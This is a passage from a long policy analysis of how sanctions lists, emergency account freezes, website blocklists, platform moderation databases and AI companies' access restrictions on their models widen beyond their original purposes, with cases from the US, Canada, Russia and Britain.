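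A German case shows how lopsided the decision to drop a sanctioned customer can be. In November 2018, after the United States restored its sanctions on Iran, a subsidiary of Deutsche Telekom cut off the telephone and internet lines of Bank Melli, an Iranian state bank with a branch in Hamburg. Bank Melli paid the subsidiary about €2,000 a month, while the parent group earned roughly half its revenue in the United States. European Union law prohibited European companies from obeying those American sanctions, but the bank still had to go to court over its phone lines.

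Some apparent over-compliance is ordinary compliance. The judges in *Prost v. Trump* complain that they can no longer use credit cards, Amazon or Google, or book travel, and that some can no longer get health insurance. Amazon, Google and the main card networks are American, so the order binds them. By contrast, no Dutch sanction requires a Dutch bank to refuse euro services to a Canadian judge in The Hague.

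Just Security's *New International Criminal Court Sanctions and the Threat to U.S. Democracy*, an article by one of the lawyers who sued over the sanctions order, reports that banks and technology companies outside the United States have refused service to listed people because they feared losing access to the American financial system. It is hard to establish how many customers banks turn away for this reason, because banks rarely have to explain their refusals.

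### A list ten times as long

The sanctions list grew from 912 names in 2000 to 9,421 in 2021, according to Morrison Foerster's *No Surprises, But Fascinating Statistics on the Growth of Sanctions* (2021), which summarises a Treasury review. Over the same period, the number of sanctions authorities (the laws and orders that allow listings) rose from 69 to 176. The average number of names per authority therefore rose from about 13 to about 54. Part of the growth came from new public decisions to create authorities, but more came from heavier use of each authority.

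Heavier use of sanctions need not mean that officials relaxed their standards. *The Treasury 2021 Sanctions Review* (U.S. Treasury, 2021) reports more than 12,000 additions to the sanctions list and nearly 3,000 removals over about 20 years. That is roughly 600 additions and 150 removals a year, with annual removals equal to about 3 per cent of the list's average length over the period. If officials kept adding 600 names and removing 3 per cent of the list each year, it would grow until it held around 20,000 names.

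OFAC removes names much more readily than the Commerce Department does. Its removals equalled about a quarter of its additions, compared with less than 6 per cent for Commerce's Entity List. Some of these removals came in batches. For example, OFAC removed more than a hundred names when President Obama ended the sanctions programme on Burma in 2016.

The surge in sanctions listings after Russia invaded Ukraine fits the defenders' prediction that targets change when the danger does. CNAS counted 743 additions in 2021 and 2,275 in 2022, of which 1,698 concerned Russia. OFAC added about 2,500 names in 2023 and more than 3,000 in 2024, many of them connected with the war. By the end of 2024 the list probably held more than 15,000 names.

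### Judges and prosecutors in The Hague

A 1998 treaty created the International Criminal Court (ICC) to try war crimes, crimes against humanity and genocide when national courts cannot or will not. The court claims jurisdiction over crimes on its members' territory, whoever commits them. The United States and Israel never joined, and the American government holds that the court may not try their citizens without their governments' consent. But Afghanistan is a member and the court has accepted Palestine as one, so American soldiers and Israeli leaders could face charges.

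In September 2020 the first Trump administration sanctioned the International Criminal Court's chief prosecutor, Fatou Bensouda, and one of her colleagues over an investigation of American forces in Afghanistan. President Biden cancelled the order in April 2021, although his government's view of the threat had not changed. His secretary of state called the sanctions "inappropriate and ineffective" but still rejected the court's claim to jurisdiction over Americans.

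In November 2024 the International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants for the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and his former defence minister. A bill to sanction the court passed the House of Representatives in January 2025 but failed in the Senate, where it received 54 of the 60 votes it needed. Nine days after the Senate vote, President Trump authorized similar sanctions by executive order.

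The order was a public decision with published reasons, and its use then widened quickly:

- The chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, was first, in February 2025.
- Six judges and both deputy prosecutors followed by August.
- Two more judges joined them in December, for what the Associated Press' *Rubio hits 2 more International Criminal Court judges with sanctions* (2025) describes as their role in investigating Israeli officials.
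- In August 2026 the State Department added the court's president, Tomoko Akane, and a senior trial lawyer.
- On 9 October 2026 the Treasury listed the court itself.

The stated reasons widened too. In 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the court a "national security threat" and an "instrument for lawfare", and the court called the sanctions a flagrant attack on its independence, according to Axios' *Trump administration imposes fresh sanctions on ICC officials* (2025). Al-Monitor (2026) reports that Rubio had already announced a campaign to "systematically disable" the court when he listed Akane. Just Security notes that he did not connect her listing to any particular investigation.

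The sanctions on the whole court took effect gradually. *US hits International Criminal Court with sweeping sanctions* (Lee, 2026) reports that American companies and individuals have six months to wind down their business with it. *U.S. sanctions International Criminal Court* (Xinhua, 2026) adds that the Treasury issued licences covering the court's computer services, pension plan and detainees. The State Department said the 180-day licence for the court's operations, which runs out in early April 2027, would give member countries time to address American concerns, so the sanctions are partly a bargaining tool, like the suspended affiliates rule.

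Whether these listings depart from their purpose depends on whether they are judged against the 2025 order or the 1977 act. They fit the order, which is entirely about the court. The judges rely on the act, arguing that Congress meant it for people such as terrorists, drug traffickers and weapons proliferators. The administration's best reply is a 2002 law that authorises the president to use "all means necessary" to free Americans, and officials of allies including Israel, if the court detains them. Congress evidently considered the court a threat long before Trump did. But the 2002 law concerns people in custody, and freezing the assets of a judge who approved a warrant goes far beyond that.

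The changes since February 2025 look more like drift. Within 20 months, a control that the administration had justified by citing particular cases became a means of closing the institution. Officials announced each step, but none required a vote or a hearing, and each modestly extended the last.

### The UN rapporteur and the Americans who sued

The United States also used the order against people and organisations outside the court. In July 2025 Rubio listed Francesca Albanese, an Italian lawyer who reports to the United Nations on human rights in the Palestinian territories. He cited her letters to American companies and her work with the ICC on efforts to prosecute Americans and Israelis. Albanese replied that the United States was trying to intimidate her for documenting crimes in Gaza. In September the State Department listed three Palestinian human rights organisations that had supplied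 the court with evidence.

UN rules prevent Albanese from suing, so her husband and daughter, who are American citizens, sued in February 2026. Judge Richard Leon ruled for them on 13 May and wrote that she had "done nothing more than speak", according to Common Dreams' *'Albanese Has Done Nothing More Than Speak!' Judge Blocks Trump Sanctions* (2026). The Treasury took her off the list, but an appeals court suspended the ruling. She went back on the list on 27 May, according to Firmin's *Trump Administration Weaponises Sanctions Against Human Rights* (2026). In June the appeals court let the sanctions stand while the case continues, as Israel National News' *US appeals court reinstates sanctions on anti-Israel UN envoy Francesca Albanese* (2026) reports, and she is still on the list.

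Americans who worked with the court have done much better. In July 2025 a judge in Maine protected two human rights advocates. Twelve days later Furman (2025), in *Rona v. Trump*, permanently barred officials from enforcing the order against two law professors. He noted that the order closely resembled the 2020 order, which another court had already found likely unconstitutional. When an American prosecutor at the court sued, the government gave him a licence to keep working and avoided a ruling.

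These decisions helped only the people who had sued. *Why a Case Against ICC Sanctions Is a Major Victory for Palestine* (Hurowitz, 2026) reports that on 23 November 2026 another judge extended the protection to all Americans who share evidence with the ICC, Albanese or the three Palestinian groups. The ruling does not unfreeze anyone's account.

In the Albanese case, two appeal judges suggested that a foreigner acting abroad may have no right to free speech under the US constitution. Kimberly Prost and two other sanctioned judges, who sued in June 2026, face the same obstacle. Prost once ran the UN office that reviews appeals from people on its al-Qaeda list, so she knows better than most how hard it is to be removed from a sanctions list. By contrast, officials have had to back down where the people affected could hold them to account, which fits Justice Jackson's reasoning.

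### Alexandre de Moraes

In July 2025 the Treasury sanctioned Alexandre de Moraes, the Brazilian Supreme Court judge overseeing the trial of former president Jair Bolsonaro, a Trump ally, on charges of plotting a coup. It used the Magnitsky programme, which exists to punish serious human rights abuse and corruption, and accused Moraes of arbitrary detentions and of suppressing free speech.

The charge had some basis. Moraes had ordered social media companies to remove accounts and in 2024 suspended the platform X throughout Brazil, and some Brazilian lawyers thought he had too much power. But William Browder, who led the campaign for the Magnitsky laws, said the laws were not meant for someone like Moraes. President Lula called the listing an attack on Brazil's courts, and Moraes said he would ignore it and keep working.

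The court convicted Bolsonaro in September 2025. Less than two weeks later, the Treasury listed Moraes's wife and an institute belonging to the family. Bolsonaro began serving a 27-year sentence in November. On 12 December, while the two governments were repairing their trade relations, the Treasury removed Moraes, his wife and the institute from the list. Officials said that keeping Moraes on it no longer served American foreign policy.

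The Moraes listing is a clearer case of drift by targeting than the ICC listings, because the president wrote no new order and the programme's published criteria stayed the same. His removal from the list does not fit the defenders' account either, because by then he had finished the trial without changing his conduct.

### Canada's frozen accounts

In early 2022, truck drivers and other protesters against Covid-19 rules blocked central Ottawa and several border crossings. On 14 February, the Canadian government invoked the Emergencies Act for the first time. One of its orders required banks to freeze the accounts of anyone taking part, directly or indirectly, in the blockades. The banks needed no court order, and the government protected them from lawsuits if they acted in good faith. They froze about 280 accounts holding nearly 8 million Canadian dollars, mostly using names from the police.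 They released the accounts within about a week, after the protests had ended.

Every target opposed the government's policy, the outcome that critics of selective controls fear. The government replied that the test was taking part in an illegal blockade and that people could hold the same opinions at home. The police said they had not given banks a list of donors. But the order gave people no procedure for contesting a freeze, and it left banks' compliance departments to interpret the vague word "indirectly".

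The freeze was fast partly because Canadian banks already checked their customers against lists of terrorists and sanctioned foreigners. The government only had to supply new names. In Volokh's example, voters are similarly tempted to expand surveillance once their town has paid for cameras.

A public inquiry concluded in 2023, with some reluctance, that the government had met the legal threshold for using the Emergencies Act. The Federal Court disagreed in January 2024, and the Federal Court of Appeal upheld its ruling two years later. Both courts found that the measures violated protesters' freedom of expression and their right against unreasonable search and seizure (Canada Free Press, *Justice Centre disappointed Supreme Court will hear Emergencies Act appeal*).

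On 22 October 2026 the Supreme Court of Canada agreed to hear the government's appeal (Bronskill, 2026, *Supreme Court of Canada to hear federal appeal*). The government accuses the lower courts of "second-guessing with the benefit of 20/20 hindsight" (The Canadian Press, 2026, *Lower courts’ reasoning ‘neuters’ Emergencies Act, government tells Supreme Court*). The Canadian Civil Liberties Association, one of the groups that challenged the measures, promises to defend what it calls its historic victory (CCLA, 2026, *Emergencies Act Case*).

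### Charities and counter-terrorism rules

Rules against financing terrorism have a legitimate use. The Holy Land Foundation was one of the largest Muslim charities in the United States when the Treasury froze its assets in 2001, and in 2008 a jury convicted its leaders of sending about $12 million to the Palestinian armed group Hamas. But the same rules give governments a respectable reason to investigate any organisation that receives money from abroad.

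The main international standards come from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), a body that rates how well countries combat money laundering and terrorist financing. Banks are wary of countries on its "grey list", so governments want to satisfy it. In October 2001 FATF told governments to review their laws on non-profit organisations, which it called "particularly vulnerable" to abuse by terrorists. FATF dropped that description in 2016 and has since acknowledged that some governments misuse its standards.

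In December 2020, Turkey passed a law that was titled as a measure on the financing of weapons of mass destruction, but most of its articles dealt with other matters. It let the interior ministry suspend staff of non-profit groups who had been charged with terrorism offences, which Turkish prosecutors also bring against journalists and lawyers. The same month, shortly before a presidential election, Uganda froze the accounts of several organisations, including its national forum of non-governmental groups, on suspicion of financing terrorism. It unfroze the accounts after the vote.

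Turkey's parliament adopted its law openly, so only the way officials apply it could count as drift. Uganda's freeze fits the definition better because officials used existing powers and terrorism does not easily explain its timing.

Under a newer American law that reaches domestic organisations directly, Florida officials have designated the Council on American-Islamic Relations, a civil rights group, and its Florida chapter as terrorist organisations. According to the ACLU's *Court Agrees Trump Administration’s ICC Sanctions Likely Violate Advocates’ First Amendment Rights*, a federal judge declined to reverse the designations but granted the groups narrow relief, and they plan to appeal.

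Banks also refuse some business on their own initiative. In a 2017 survey for the Charity & Security Network, an American coalition, two-thirds of US non-profits working abroad reported trouble with banks, most often delayed transfers. Only about 6 per cent had lost an account, but a delay can matter a great deal to a charity that pays for medicine or fuel as it needs them.

### How many listings are off-purpose?

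Nobody appears to have measured what share of American listings falls outside the purpose of the programme that produced them, but a rough minimum can be calculated. The ICC order accounts for 18 names: nine judges, three prosecutors, a trial lawyer, the court, Albanese and the three Palestinian groups. Moraes, his wife and the institute bring the total to 21, or about one in 700 of the 15,000 names listed. Even ten times that number would be below 2 per cent.

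Most names on the sanctions list belong to drug traffickers, armed groups, Iranian procurement firms, Russian arms makers and the companies that serve them. Some of these listings will be mistaken, but their purpose is clear.

This lower bound has two weaknesses. It counts only cases prominent enough for journalists and lawyers to notice, so it would miss a Lebanese shipping agent whom an official listed as a favour to a rival. It also depends on judgement in borderline cases. In October 2025 the Treasury listed Colombia's president, Gustavo Petro, a vocal critic of Trump, for allowing drug cartels to flourish. He denied it and pointed to his government's record seizures of cocaine. An outsider who cannot see the Treasury's evidence cannot tell whether his listing belongs with those of the traffickers or those of the judges.

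Dividing by the whole list also hides the trend, because most of its names were added in earlier years. If the Treasury has added 2,000 names since the start of 2025, the 21 known cases are about 1 per cent of them. The Treasury had never listed an ICC official before 2020, when it listed two. The share seems to be rising, as critics predict, though from almost nothing and mostly under a single administration.

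Even a small share of sanctions designations can do a lot of damage if officials concentrate them on one institution. Nine of the 18 judges on the International Criminal Court are on the sanctions list.

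## Internet blocking and content moderation

Governments can reach publishers through the internet providers and platforms that carry their work, much as sanctions reach people through their banks. Britain began blocking websites to stop child abuse images, and Russia did so partly for the same reason. Within two years, Russian officials were using their system against opposition news sites. The British list still contains only child abuse material after more than two decades, but a judge ordered that the equipment behind it also be used against film piracy.

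### Lists, fingerprints and house rules

A blocklist is a list of web addresses that internet providers stop their customers from reaching. BT, Britain's largest provider, launched a blocking system called Cleanfeed in 2004, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Twentieth Century Fox Film Corp. v. British Telecommunications PLC* (2011). Richard Clayton, a Cambridge security researcher, explains on the blog Light Blue Touchpaper that Cleanfeed works in two stages. The network first diverts traffic bound for a suspect IP address, the number that identifies a machine on the internet, to a separate computer. That computer then checks which page the customer requested and blocks it only if it is on the list.

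The second stage protects unrelated websites that share an IP address with a blocked one, since a provider that blocks by address alone cuts them all off. Voorhoof (2020), in *ECtHR*, summarises four Russian cases, one of which concerned this kind of collateral blocking. Encryption has made precise blocking harder. When a connection is encrypted, the provider can usually see which site a customer is visiting but not which page, so it has to block the whole site or allow all of it. Clayton predicted in 2011 that customers could get round Cleanfeed by adding an "s" to "http".

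Platforms such as Facebook and YouTube hold their users' files, so they can check each upload against a database of fingerprints. A fingerprint, or hash, is a number that software computes from an image or video. Another copy of the file will produce a matching number, but nobody can rebuild the image from the number, so companies can share the database without sharing the pictures.

Platforms also have their own rules, which often forbid lawful content and usually apply worldwide. An official who wants a lawful post removed can report it as a breach of those rules. The company then decides whether to remove it, and the user may never learn that an official was involved.

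### Russia's register

Russia passed its first internet censorship law in 2012. According to EFF, an American digital rights group, officials claimed that they would use the new register of banned sites mainly against child pornography, drug use and material promoting suicide. In December 2013, parliament passed a law that let the Prosecutor General demand, without a court order, the blocking of sites that called for mass disorder, extremism or unauthorised gatherings. He sent his demands to Roskomnadzor, the telecoms regulator, which instructed the internet providers. EWDN's *Russian authorities tighten screws on online media* reports that the law took effect on 1 February 2014 and that Roskomnadzor used it in at least 20 decisions that month.

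On 13 March 2014, as Russia was about to annex Crimea, Roskomnadzor announced that it was blocking three news and opinion sites critical of the government: Grani.ru, Kasparov.ru and EJ.ru. It said it had added them to the "unified register of banned content" at the prosecutor's request, according to Reporters Without Borders' *How far will the crackdown on dissent go?* (2014). It also blocked the blog of opposition leader Alexei Navalny, on the ground that the terms of his house arrest barred him from using the internet. RFE/RL's *Dear users! We apologize, but access to the requested site is restricted* describes that block as brief.

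The European Court of Human Rights, in *OOO Flavus and Others v. Russia* (2020), quoted the prosecutor's request to block EJ.ru, Grani.ru and Kasparov.ru. EJ.ru had a section on the trials that followed a 2012 protest in Moscow's Bolotnaya Square, and the prosecutor argued that articles treating rallies for the defendants as acceptable were "essentially a call for participation". The prosecutor objected to a Grani.ru article about arrests at one of these rallies. Kasparov.ru had shown a pamphlet urging Crimeans not to surrender, which the prosecutor called incitement to "unlawful actions", a category the law did not contain.

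Roskomnadzor was supposed to identify the offending page so that the site's owner could remove it and have the site unblocked. Officials instead entered the address of the entire site in the space for the page's address. The owner of Kasparov.ru guessed which picture was the problem, replaced it and asked for the site to be unblocked, but got no answer. The government later claimed that officials had checked the site and still found banned material. Moscow judges rejected complaints from the owners of all three blocked sites, holding that the blocks had not affected the owners' rights.

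The European Court ruled for the owners six years after the blocks. By then the prosecutor's office had other methods too. When EJ.ru's owner opened a new website, officials blocked it as a "mirror" of the old one without identifying anything unlawful on it, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. The court has since ruled for Novaya Gazeta and 161 other applicants whom Russia had punished or blocked over the war in Ukraine, according to Blackstone Chambers, a set of barristers in London.

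The 2013 law was a public decision, although Russia's parliament had so little opposition that there was little chance to contest it. The prosecutor's use of the law is a clearer case of drift. The law banned calls to protest, and within six weeks officials were applying that ban to journalists who reported on protests.

### Britain's list and BT's equipment

BT built Cleanfeed to enforce a list kept by the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a charity that the internet industry founded in 1996. IWF analysts look at each page and list it only if it contains child abuse images that are criminal under UK law. Most entries are single pages, and the IWF lists a whole site only if it exists to distribute such images.

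IWF's *URL List* reports that the charity listed 260,699 addresses in 2025, but that the list held 6,923 on an average day. If the list's length was steady, an address stayed on it for about ten days on average. At the Treasury's past rate of removal, a name on the American sanctions list would stay there for about 33 years. An analyst can quickly check whether an image is still online, and the charity removes the address as soon as the image is gone.

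The IWF has made mistakes. In 2008 it listed a Wikipedia page that showed a 1970s album cover with a photograph of a naked girl. Providers' filters then disrupted Wikipedia for users across Britain. Mike Godwin, the lawyer for Wikipedia's parent foundation, recalled that when he protested, the IWF told him it had held an appeal "on your behalf and you've lost". The Open Rights Group wiki's *Internet Watch Foundation* records that the charity later revised its appeals procedure, and a senior analyst who had no part in the original decision now reassesses the page. An appellant who is still unhappy can go to the police and then to a tribunal, which must give written reasons, according to the IWF's *Complaints*.

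Open Rights Group's *Informal Censorship* finds weaknesses in the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) blocklist. No independent body reviews a listing beforehand, the IWF does not publish the findings of appeals, and internet providers need not tell customers why a page is missing. But the group credits the IWF with choosing to keep its remit narrow.

Cleanfeed, BT's blocking system, was later put to wider use. In 2010, film studios won a copyright case against the company behind Newzbin, a website that helped people find pirated films. The site closed, but unknown operators soon opened a nearly identical one, Newzbin2, offshore. The studios could not reach them, so they asked the High Court to make BT block the site. Clayton noted at the time that BT used Cleanfeed only against child abuse images.

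BT argued that a blocking order would violate freedom of expression and amount to general monitoring of its customers. Mr Justice Arnold rejected both arguments in July 2011, as the European Audiovisual Observatory explains. The case summary *Twentieth Century Fox Film Corp and Others v British Telecommunications Plc* adds that he reasoned BT could not deny being able to prevent abuse of its service, because it had advertised its ability to prevent other kinds. He thought the block would be justified even if it stopped only a minority of users.

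SCL's *Newzbin Block* (2011), from a British society for technology law, reproduces the final order, which gave BT 14 days to comply and let it do so simply by using Cleanfeed. The order also let the studios send BT further addresses for the same site without returning to the judge. SCL's *Online Copyright Infringement* (2011) adds that the studios considered this a test case and meant to seek orders against the other large providers.

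In Volokh's example, a town that has paid for street cameras can add face recognition cheaply. Cleanfeed likewise made it cheap to block pirates, and BT could no longer argue that blocking was impossible. But a judge approved the blocking in a reasoned public decision under an existing copyright statute, after hearing from a company with every reason to resist, so this was not drift. Managing IP's *Website blocking ‘open ended’ but ISPs hold firm* reports that blocking orders have since widened in scope, but that providers will act only on a court's order.

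### Why the two countries diverged

| | IWF list | Newzbin2 order | Russian blocks of March 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A charity's analysts | A High Court judge | The Prosecutor General or a deputy |
| Test | Child abuse images that are criminal under UK law | A site that infringes copyright | Calls for disorder, extremism or unauthorised gatherings |
| Can a provider refuse? | Yes, in law | Only by persuading the court | No |
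| Independent check | On appeal, after listing | A hearing before the block | Courts that deferred to the prosecutor, after the block |

One explanation is that the IWF's subject is unusually clear. Analysts rarely disagree about whether a picture shows child abuse, but almost any news report about a protest might encourage someone to attend the next one. Yet Russia's register also began with child pornography, and parliament still added vaguer subjects later.

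Ownership of the list may matter more here. The IWF cannot force anyone to use its list, so British providers could drop it if the charity began listing political sites, a choice Russian providers did not have. The British arrangement was never wholly voluntary, since ministers had threatened to legislate if providers failed to adopt blocking. But to extend blocking to another subject, ministers would have had to persuade the charity and dozens of companies, or pass a law.

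An obvious weakness of the comparison is that Russia was becoming more authoritarian for reasons unrelated to website blocking, and would probably have silenced these sites without a child protection register. At most, the register made this quicker. The contrast within Britain is better evidence because the list and the equipment shared a country, courts and a provider. The list still covered only its original subject, while the equipment came to be used for a new one.

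Some British officials now want quicker blocking. Under the Online Safety Act of 2023, the regulator Ofcom can ask a court to block a service that breaks its duties to users. In a letter to a House of Lords committee in October 2026, Griffiths (2026), in *Online Safety Act*, suggested several changes on Ofcom's behalf:

- Courts could block a site for an unpaid fine alone.
- In urgent cases, Ofcom could get a temporary order after showing grounds to suspect a breach, instead of a likely one.
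- An order could expand to cover copies of a site without a new hearing.
- Ofcom might gain a power to make platforms act in an emergency without going to court first, subject to limits and safeguards.

Russia's treatment of EJ.ru's owner shows what can go wrong if nobody independent checks that a "copy" really is one. *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?* (Smith, 2026) argues that any scheme giving a regulator such wide powers needs safeguards, and that these were always likely to make it slow. Parliament would have to pass any change openly. Supporters of the Act already call it a paper tiger, while critics complain that it leads platforms to remove too much.

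### Censorship creep

In *Extremist Speech, Compelled Conformity, and Censorship Creep* (2018), the legal scholar Danielle Citron calls the growth of speech policies beyond their original goals "censorship creep." Her main example of this form of function creep is European pressure on American platforms.

In 2008 Senator Joseph Lieberman demanded that YouTube remove hundreds of Al-Qaeda videos. YouTube took down about 80 and left many others up, knowing that any US law against them would probably be unconstitutional. European governments made a more credible threat after the 2015 terrorist attacks, warning platforms of heavy penalties unless they removed extremist posts quickly. In May 2016 Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube agreed with the European Commission to review reports of hate speech within 24 hours.

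That December, the Commission found that the companies had reviewed only 40 per cent of reports in time and removed 28 per cent of the posts. Věra Jourová, the commissioner responsible, warned that they would have to improve if they wanted to avoid legislation. She also complained that they had failed to remove "online radicalisation" and "fake news", neither of which the agreement covered. The day before the Commission published its findings, the four companies announced a shared database of terrorist images. They had rejected the idea earlier that year, partly because they feared governments would use it to silence critics.

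Citron blames the spread of content controls to new material on vague definitions, the worldwide reach of platform rules and the secrecy in which companies apply them. The Commission's own test supports her point about definitions. Platforms removed about 60 per cent of the posts reported by some of the twelve organisations, but only 5 per cent of those reported by others. She contrasts these controls with the American database of digital fingerprints of child abuse images, which the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children runs and which has not been extended to other material. As with Cleanfeed, however, the technique has spread. In 2017 Facebook began using image matching against intimate photographs posted without consent, and Citron urged it to train moderators not to extend the practice further.

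Her evidence for creep is mostly about what officials demanded. She shows that Jourová wanted more than the agreement covered, but the companies' removal rate of 28 per cent suggests they were still refusing many requests. The later history of the terrorism database is a better test of creep.

### The terrorism database

The four companies founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) in 2017 to run the database. At first the database included only images and videos from organisations on a UN sanctions list of Al-Qaeda, the Islamic State and their associates. In 2019, after a gunman broadcast his attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, GIFCT expanded it to include films that attackers make of their own violence. In 2021 GIFCT added attackers' manifestos and branded propaganda. Members now classify files mostly by what they show, instead of by which group made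 them.

GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026) counts about 2.4 million fingerprints, representing some 408,000 distinct items, and 39 member companies. The members that joined in 2025 include TikTok, Roblox and the AI company Anthropic. About 92 per cent of the fingerprints have a label for the type of content. Roughly 70 per cent of the database is labelled as glorifying terrorism, and about 2 per cent as imminent threats. Glorification is also harder to recognise, because a news report or a museum exhibit may use the same footage as a recruiter.

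This widening had a good reason, although it looks like the creep that Citron expected. The UN list covers only one kind of terrorism, so the database consisted largely of Islamist material, as Counter Terror Business explains. A white supremacist's manifesto did not qualify. Extending the database to other attackers made the control more even-handed. The update was also arguably justified because the database's original purpose, stopping terrorist propaganda, plainly covered the Christchurch video. GIFCT (2021) announced the second review in an open letter and asked outside experts for proposals.

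When a file matches, each company decides under its own rules whether to remove it. But few companies will want to publish something that others have marked as terrorist material. Members have commented on only about 2 per cent of the fingerprints. Outsiders cannot see the files, so they cannot sample entries from 2018 and 2025 to find out whether the share of news footage or satire has risen.

### Pressure without an order

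Police can get posts removed without using formal powers. Citron reports that a British police unit had 249,091 items taken down from 2010 to 2015 and that, according to officials, it did not need to issue legal notices because companies were so cooperative. Europol, the EU's police agency, has described compliance with its own requests as voluntary.

American courts have tried to distinguish persuasion from threats. In 2015 a federal appeals court ordered the sheriff of Cook County, Illinois, to stop pressing credit card companies to cut off Backpage, a site that carried sex advertisements. In 2024 the Supreme Court decided two more cases and reached very different results.

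The first case concerned Maria Vullo, who regulated insurers in New York. After a school shooting in 2018, she urged insurers and banks to consider the reputational risk of dealing with the National Rifle Association (NRA), the gun owners' lobby. The NRA alleged that she had also privately offered to overlook violations at Lloyd's of London if it stopped insuring gun groups. In NRA v. Vullo the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that such conduct, if proved, would violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech. An official may criticise a group but may not use regulatory power to make companies punish it for its views. In July 2025 an appeals court held Vullo immune from a claim for damages, which made the NRA's victory partly symbolic.

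In Murthy v. Missouri, two states and five social media users complained that the Biden administration had pressed platforms to remove posts about Covid-19 and the 2020 election. The court ruled against them six to three without deciding whether the pressure was lawful. Platforms had already been removing similar posts on their own judgement, and the plaintiffs could not show that officials had caused the removals at issue.

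A hypothetical example shows why it is so hard to prove that official pressure caused a particular removal. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts about vaccines a month, and 1,200 once officials start complaining. The officials have caused 200 removals, but each of the 1,200 users can show only a one in six chance that theirs was among them, so none can prove that the pressure was probably to blame. The NRA had an easier task because it was a single target and could describe a particular bargain.

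The pressure continued under the next president. In January 2025, Donald Trump ordered federal officials not to restrict Americans' speech. That October, his attorney general, Pam Bondi, demanded that Apple remove ICEBlock, an app on which people reported sightings of immigration agents. Apple removed it, citing risks to officers' safety. The developer sued in December. Bondi's public account of her demand may help the case, because the plaintiffs in Murthy had no such evidence that officials caused the platforms' decisions. The administration has also barred the former EU commissioner Thierry Breton and four campaigners from the United States over European pressure on platforms. In November 2026, Smith still described a perception among American politicians that British and EU online safety laws overreach.

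### The duty to serve everyone

As common carriers, telephone companies and railways have long had to serve anyone who pays the standard price, whatever they think of the customer. In 2016 the Council of Europe, the body behind the European Court of Human Rights, similarly recommended that internet providers generally treat traffic equally regardless of its sender or content.

A legal duty to treat traffic equally does not stop a government from ordering a block, but it lets a company refuse an informal request on the grounds that the law forbids it to choose what to block. The duty also rules out some useful blocking. Open Rights Group doubts that British providers' voluntary blocking of child abuse images was compatible with EU rules on equal treatment, which seemed to require some legal process. It suggested that the government provide a simple, independent system of authorisation.

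The duty not to discriminate fits platforms less well, because choosing and ranking posts is most of what they do. Texas passed a law in 2021 to stop large platforms from removing posts because of the opinions they express. The Supreme Court returned the case to a lower court in 2024, but a majority of the justices indicated that the Constitution protects a platform's choices about its main feed.

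In 2017, Cloudflare, an American company that shields websites from attacks, handled about a tenth of all internet requests. Its policy was to serve any lawful customer, though no law required this neutrality. Hackers asked it to drop the Daily Stormer, a neo-Nazi site, so they could knock it offline. Cloudflare dropped the site that August, after the site's staff claimed that the company secretly agreed with them.

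In *Why We Terminated Daily Stormer*, Cloudflare's chief executive, Prince, explained why his own decision to drop the site was dangerous. He argued that companies lack the legitimacy of courts and legislators to decide what people may publish. Cloudflare had regularly stated that it had never dropped a customer because of political pressure, and Prince expected that it would now be harder to refuse a government that wanted a site removed. He called the decision "arbitrary" in an internal email, according to Fortune (2017). EFF warned that others would soon use the same tactic against groups with better causes.

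Cloudflare dropped the forum 8chan two years later, after a gunman who killed 23 people in El Paso had posted his manifesto there. The University of Notre Dame's *Terminating Service for 8Chan* notes that the company appealed to the rule of law to explain the decision. In September 2022 it blocked Kiwi Farms, a forum whose users organised harassment campaigns, citing an immediate threat to life. Days earlier, in a published defence of staying neutral, it had reported that many more authoritarian governments asked it to drop human rights organisations after the first two removals, often repeating Cloudflare's own reasons. It gave no figures, and it had an interest in justifying its refusal to act. Three removals in five years, among millions of customers, do not amount to a slide, but Prince had predicted the increase in requests.

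## Selective controls on AI companies and their users

Unlike Cloudflare, whose stated policy was to serve any lawful customer, the leading AI companies choose who may use their strongest models, and in 2026 the US government began to choose as well. In April, Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, withheld one model from nearly everyone, and in June it lost the right to supply two others to foreigners. It has also spent most of the year in court over a Pentagon decision that treats the company as a security risk.

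### Who gets the strongest models

Anthropic announced in April that it would not release its Claude Mythos Preview model to the public because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Instead, it gave the model to selected companies and agencies so that they could repair their own systems and browsers, as Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) explains. Saunders's *The Week Washington Found the Off-Switch on Mythos and Fable* reports that about fifty organisations were admitted to this programme, called Project Glasswing. Anthropic chose them itself, and it does not appear to have published criteria that would entitle an applicant to join or a way to appeal against being left out.

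Trusted Access for Cyber, the programme for security work that OpenAI opened in February 2026, is closer to a licence. Individuals prove their identity, and employers can apply for whole teams. OpenAI's systems then refuse fewer of their requests, and people who pass further vetting can use more permissive models. Checking identity doesn't establish what a user intends, but it helps the company find a user who misbehaves.

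Anthropic already refused to sell in China when, in September 2025, it extended the refusal to any organisation, wherever it operates, that is more than half owned by companies from China or another unsupported country. Anthropic argued that such firms might have to share data with their governments or help their military and intelligence services. A subsidiary in Singapore can work out in advance whether the rule covers it, but can escape the rule only by changing owners. The US Treasury uses nearly the same ownership test for sanctions, though no law required Anthropic to adopt one.

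Both companies let people appeal the closure of their accounts, but each company reviews its own decisions. Someone who objects to the Internet Watch Foundation's blocklist, by contrast, can eventually take the case to an outside tribunal.

The companies discriminated among users from the start, so most of this is not drift. Anthropic later extended its restrictions to Chinese-owned firms abroad, for much the same reason that it excluded customers in China, and it announced the change. Customers had no chance to contest it, but they could switch to a competitor.

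Mythos may be an exception. Chatham House mentions reports that Anthropic's engineers help the National Security Agency, which does most of America's electronic spying, use the model in operations against adversaries. Anthropic had justified restricting Mythos as a way to give defenders a head start. If the reports are right, the restriction exempts the government's own offensive operations, much as Buterin would have predicted. But Anthropic's terms for defence customers already allowed offensive cyber operations in January 2026, before it announced the model, so the exemption may predate the restriction.

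### The order of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released two models built on the same underlying system. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to Glasswing partners. Three days later the company received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring a licence before any foreign national, in any country, could use either model. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

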